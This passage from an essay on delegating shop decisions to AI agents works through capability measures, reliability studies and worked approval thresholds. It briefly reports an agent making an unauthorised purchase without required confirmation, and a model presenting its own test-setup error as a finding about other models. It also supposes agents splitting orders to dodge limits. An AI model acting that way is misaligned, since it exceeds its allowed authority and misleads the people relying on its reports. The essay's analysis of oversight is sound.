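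The limit has to be outside the agent's control. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase without its user's required confirmation. The limit also has to cover contracts and store credit as well as payments.

### Why average capability is a poor standard

A company might hope to skip the trial and rely on a general measure of a model's capability. The best-known is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long people took. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For the best models, it was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new set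 of harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

A 27-hour horizon marks tasks that the agent fails half the time, not how long it can run a shop alone. No owner would hand purchasing to an agent that got half its orders wrong. The failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. Among the tasks METR looked at close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner would want to know which group the shop's orders belong to.

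METR also reports the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. It does not report the length for 99%, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short. The curve gives a rough idea of how much shorter that length could be. It is a straight line when the log-odds of success, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), are plotted against the logarithm of task length. Going from 50% to 80% changes the log-odds by 1.39, and going from 50% to 99% changes them by 4.60, which is 3.3 times as much. If the 80% length were a fifth of the 50% length, the 99% length would be shorter than the 50% length by a factor of 5 to the power 3.3, or about 200, so a 50% length of 27 hours would mean a 99% length of about eight minutes. The fifth is only an assumption, and the curve may not hold that far from the data, but a company that needs 99% success should not plan around the 27 hours.

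The horizon is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which gives a 27-hour horizon a range of 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time of horizons moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the measure is much better for tracking progress than for deciding what to delegate.

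The tasks behind METR's chart are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from the chart with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those of the tasks models handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the real tasks would have taken a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. These were research tasks at AI companies, so the gap for a shop could be larger or smaller.

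Models do worst at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models are improving at this kind of work too. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

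Epoch AI got similar results when it tested models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. An owner choosing between them by Epoch's index of benchmark results would have missed this difference, because the two are roughly level on it.

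In an earlier pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs produced nothing, and Astra reported this as an important finding about the models. A purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by failing to reorder a product and then concluding from the low sales that nobody wants it.

Still, the result that no model passed any task makes agents look less useful than they are, because the test drops tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. An average score of 65% is therefore compatible with handing over one job today and keeping the others, but nobody could make that decision from the average.

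Researchers have begun to measure reliability separately from capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one that simulates an airline's customer service. They ran each model five times on each task. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable. The models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in the next. They handled broken tools well but did less well when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, so a manager who rewrites the purchasing policy should test the agent again. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

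One measure of consistency for a task with success rate *p* is (2*p* − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents could each get 80% of orders right but differ in consistency. If the first always gets food orders right and cleaning supplies wrong, it scores 1 on both kinds of order. If the second has a 20% chance of failing on any order, it scores 0.36. The owner can let the first agent buy food and leave cleaning supplies to the manager. The owner can't safely give the second agent any part of the job, because it could fail on any order and has only a 33% chance of getting five in a row right.

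The study has limits that matter for a shop. It used only 26 customer service tasks, a language model judged the violations, and nobody tried to trick the agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the qualities worth measuring in agents that act on the world. A shop could measure recoverability as the share of bad orders it can still cancel when it finds them.

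### An illustration: thresholds for one shop

The following thresholds are an illustration for an imaginary shop, and all the numbers about it are invented. A check of an order takes the manager five minutes and costs $5, and the manager catches 60% of serious errors. Approval stops paying once the error rate is below *c*/(*qL*). By the rule of three, *n* clean decisions put the rate below 3/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of clean decisions the shop needs:

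*n* = 3*qL*/*c*.

*L* is the most that a single error can cost under the limit. Using the maximum is cautious because most errors cost less. Each $100 of limit then requires 36 clean decisions.

| Decision | Most an error can cost | Cost of a review | Clean decisions needed | Time to collect them | When approval returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering known goods | $300 per order | $5 | 108 | 5 weeks | The agent splits an order to avoid the limit, or audits find two bad orders in a month |
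| Changing prices by up to 10% | $700 a week | $5 | 252 | 8 weeks | The agent writes to a competitor about prices, or profit stays below the manager's for four weeks |
| First orders from new suppliers | $200 per supplier | $5 | 72 | 36 weeks | The agent accepts a fake supplier that the shop has planted |
| Hiring | $10,000 | $60 | 300 | 60 years | Approval never ends |
| Dismissal | $50,000 | $180 | 500 | 500 years | Approval never ends |

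The times are based on 20 reorders, 30 price changes and two new suppliers a week, and five hires and one dismissal a year. The manager approves everything during the trial, and an error counts against the agent even if the manager stops it. Fifty orders for the same milk from the same dairy should count as one or two decisions.

Pricing needs a larger sample than reordering because a mistake can cost more. The shop takes in $1,000 a day and the manager checks prices once a week, so an agent that wrongly cuts every price by 10% loses $700 before the next check. Software blocks sales below cost. An agent could still keep a clean record while setting prices that are always slightly wrong, so the manager keeps pricing half the products, chosen at random, and compares the profits from the two halves.

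Fraud is most likely with new suppliers, so the shop adds 30 planted offers from fake companies and requires the agent to refuse all of them. By the rule of three, an agent that passes might still accept up to one in ten similar offers. That rate is tolerable only because a first order cannot exceed $200 and the software blocks deposits and contracts longer than a month.

The owner also has to be able to afford the combined losses the limits allow. Twenty bad reorders at $300 would cost $6,000, so the shop caps all outstanding reorders at $1,500. With another $700 for prices and $400 for two new suppliers, the agent can lose at most $2,600 between weekly checks.

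The shop will never collect enough evidence of its own to let the agent hire or dismiss people, so a person makes every offer and every dismissal, which employment law requires in some places anyway. The agent can still advertise jobs, conduct interviews and keep track of late arrivals. If changing the name on an application changes the agent's recommendation, the shop stops it from conducting interviews too. A retailer that hires 3,000 people a year would collect 300 hires in about five weeks, so whether an agent can be given authority over hiring depends on the size of the company as well as on the agent.

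The same formula can be used in reverse to raise the agent's limit as it completes more orders. Each order without a serious error adds $2.78 to the limit, so the agent could order up to $100 of goods without approval after 36 orders and up to $300 after 108. A serious error need not end the trial, but with one error the shop needs about 170 orders instead of 108 to be equally confident in the $300 limit.

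### Objections from both sides

People who want to delegate faster could object that no human manager has to place 108 perfect orders before getting a company card, and the test does reject many good agents. An agent that makes a serious error on 1% of orders fails about two times in three, although a review of that agent's orders is worth at most $1.80. Extending the trial to 170 orders after such a failure wastes only about $200 on unnecessary reviews. A shop that accepts 80% confidence instead of 95% needs just 58 clean orders, which is probably a better choice for decisions the agent can make only within a small limit.

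Their objection about time is harder to answer. If the AI vendor replaces its model every four months, the count will restart after the agent has proposed about 34 new suppliers, so it will never reach 72. The shop could accept a limit of $94, which 34 clean decisions justify. It could also carry over part of the old record, but nobody has shown how much of it should count for a new model.

People who want to keep the final decision with humans have reason to distrust the formula. It allows an earlier handover when reviewers are careless. If the manager catches only 14% of errors, the shop needs 25 clean reorders instead of 108, because such weak reviews are hardly worth keeping. The owner should first ask whether the manager could do better with fewer and larger decisions to review. The formula also treats a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million as equal to a $10 fee, which is wrong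 for a shop that the loss would bankrupt.

*L* should also include what other people lose, because an owner who counts only the shop's own money will hand over authority too early. If the agent overcharges a customer by $50, the shop's accounts show a gain, but the customer has lost $50. A worker who loses three months' pay in an unfair dismissal has suffered a loss even if nobody sues.

Rabanser and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that developers can optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that companies could use a good score to justify deploying an agent too soon. They consider reliability necessary but not sufficient, because an agent can consistently pursue the wrong goal. An owner can make the thresholds harder to game by keeping the planted cases secret and changing them after each trial.

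The shop can take back the agent's authority only while someone there still knows how to buy stock. The manager could stay in practice by placing one order in twenty, or one a week at this shop, without the agent's help.
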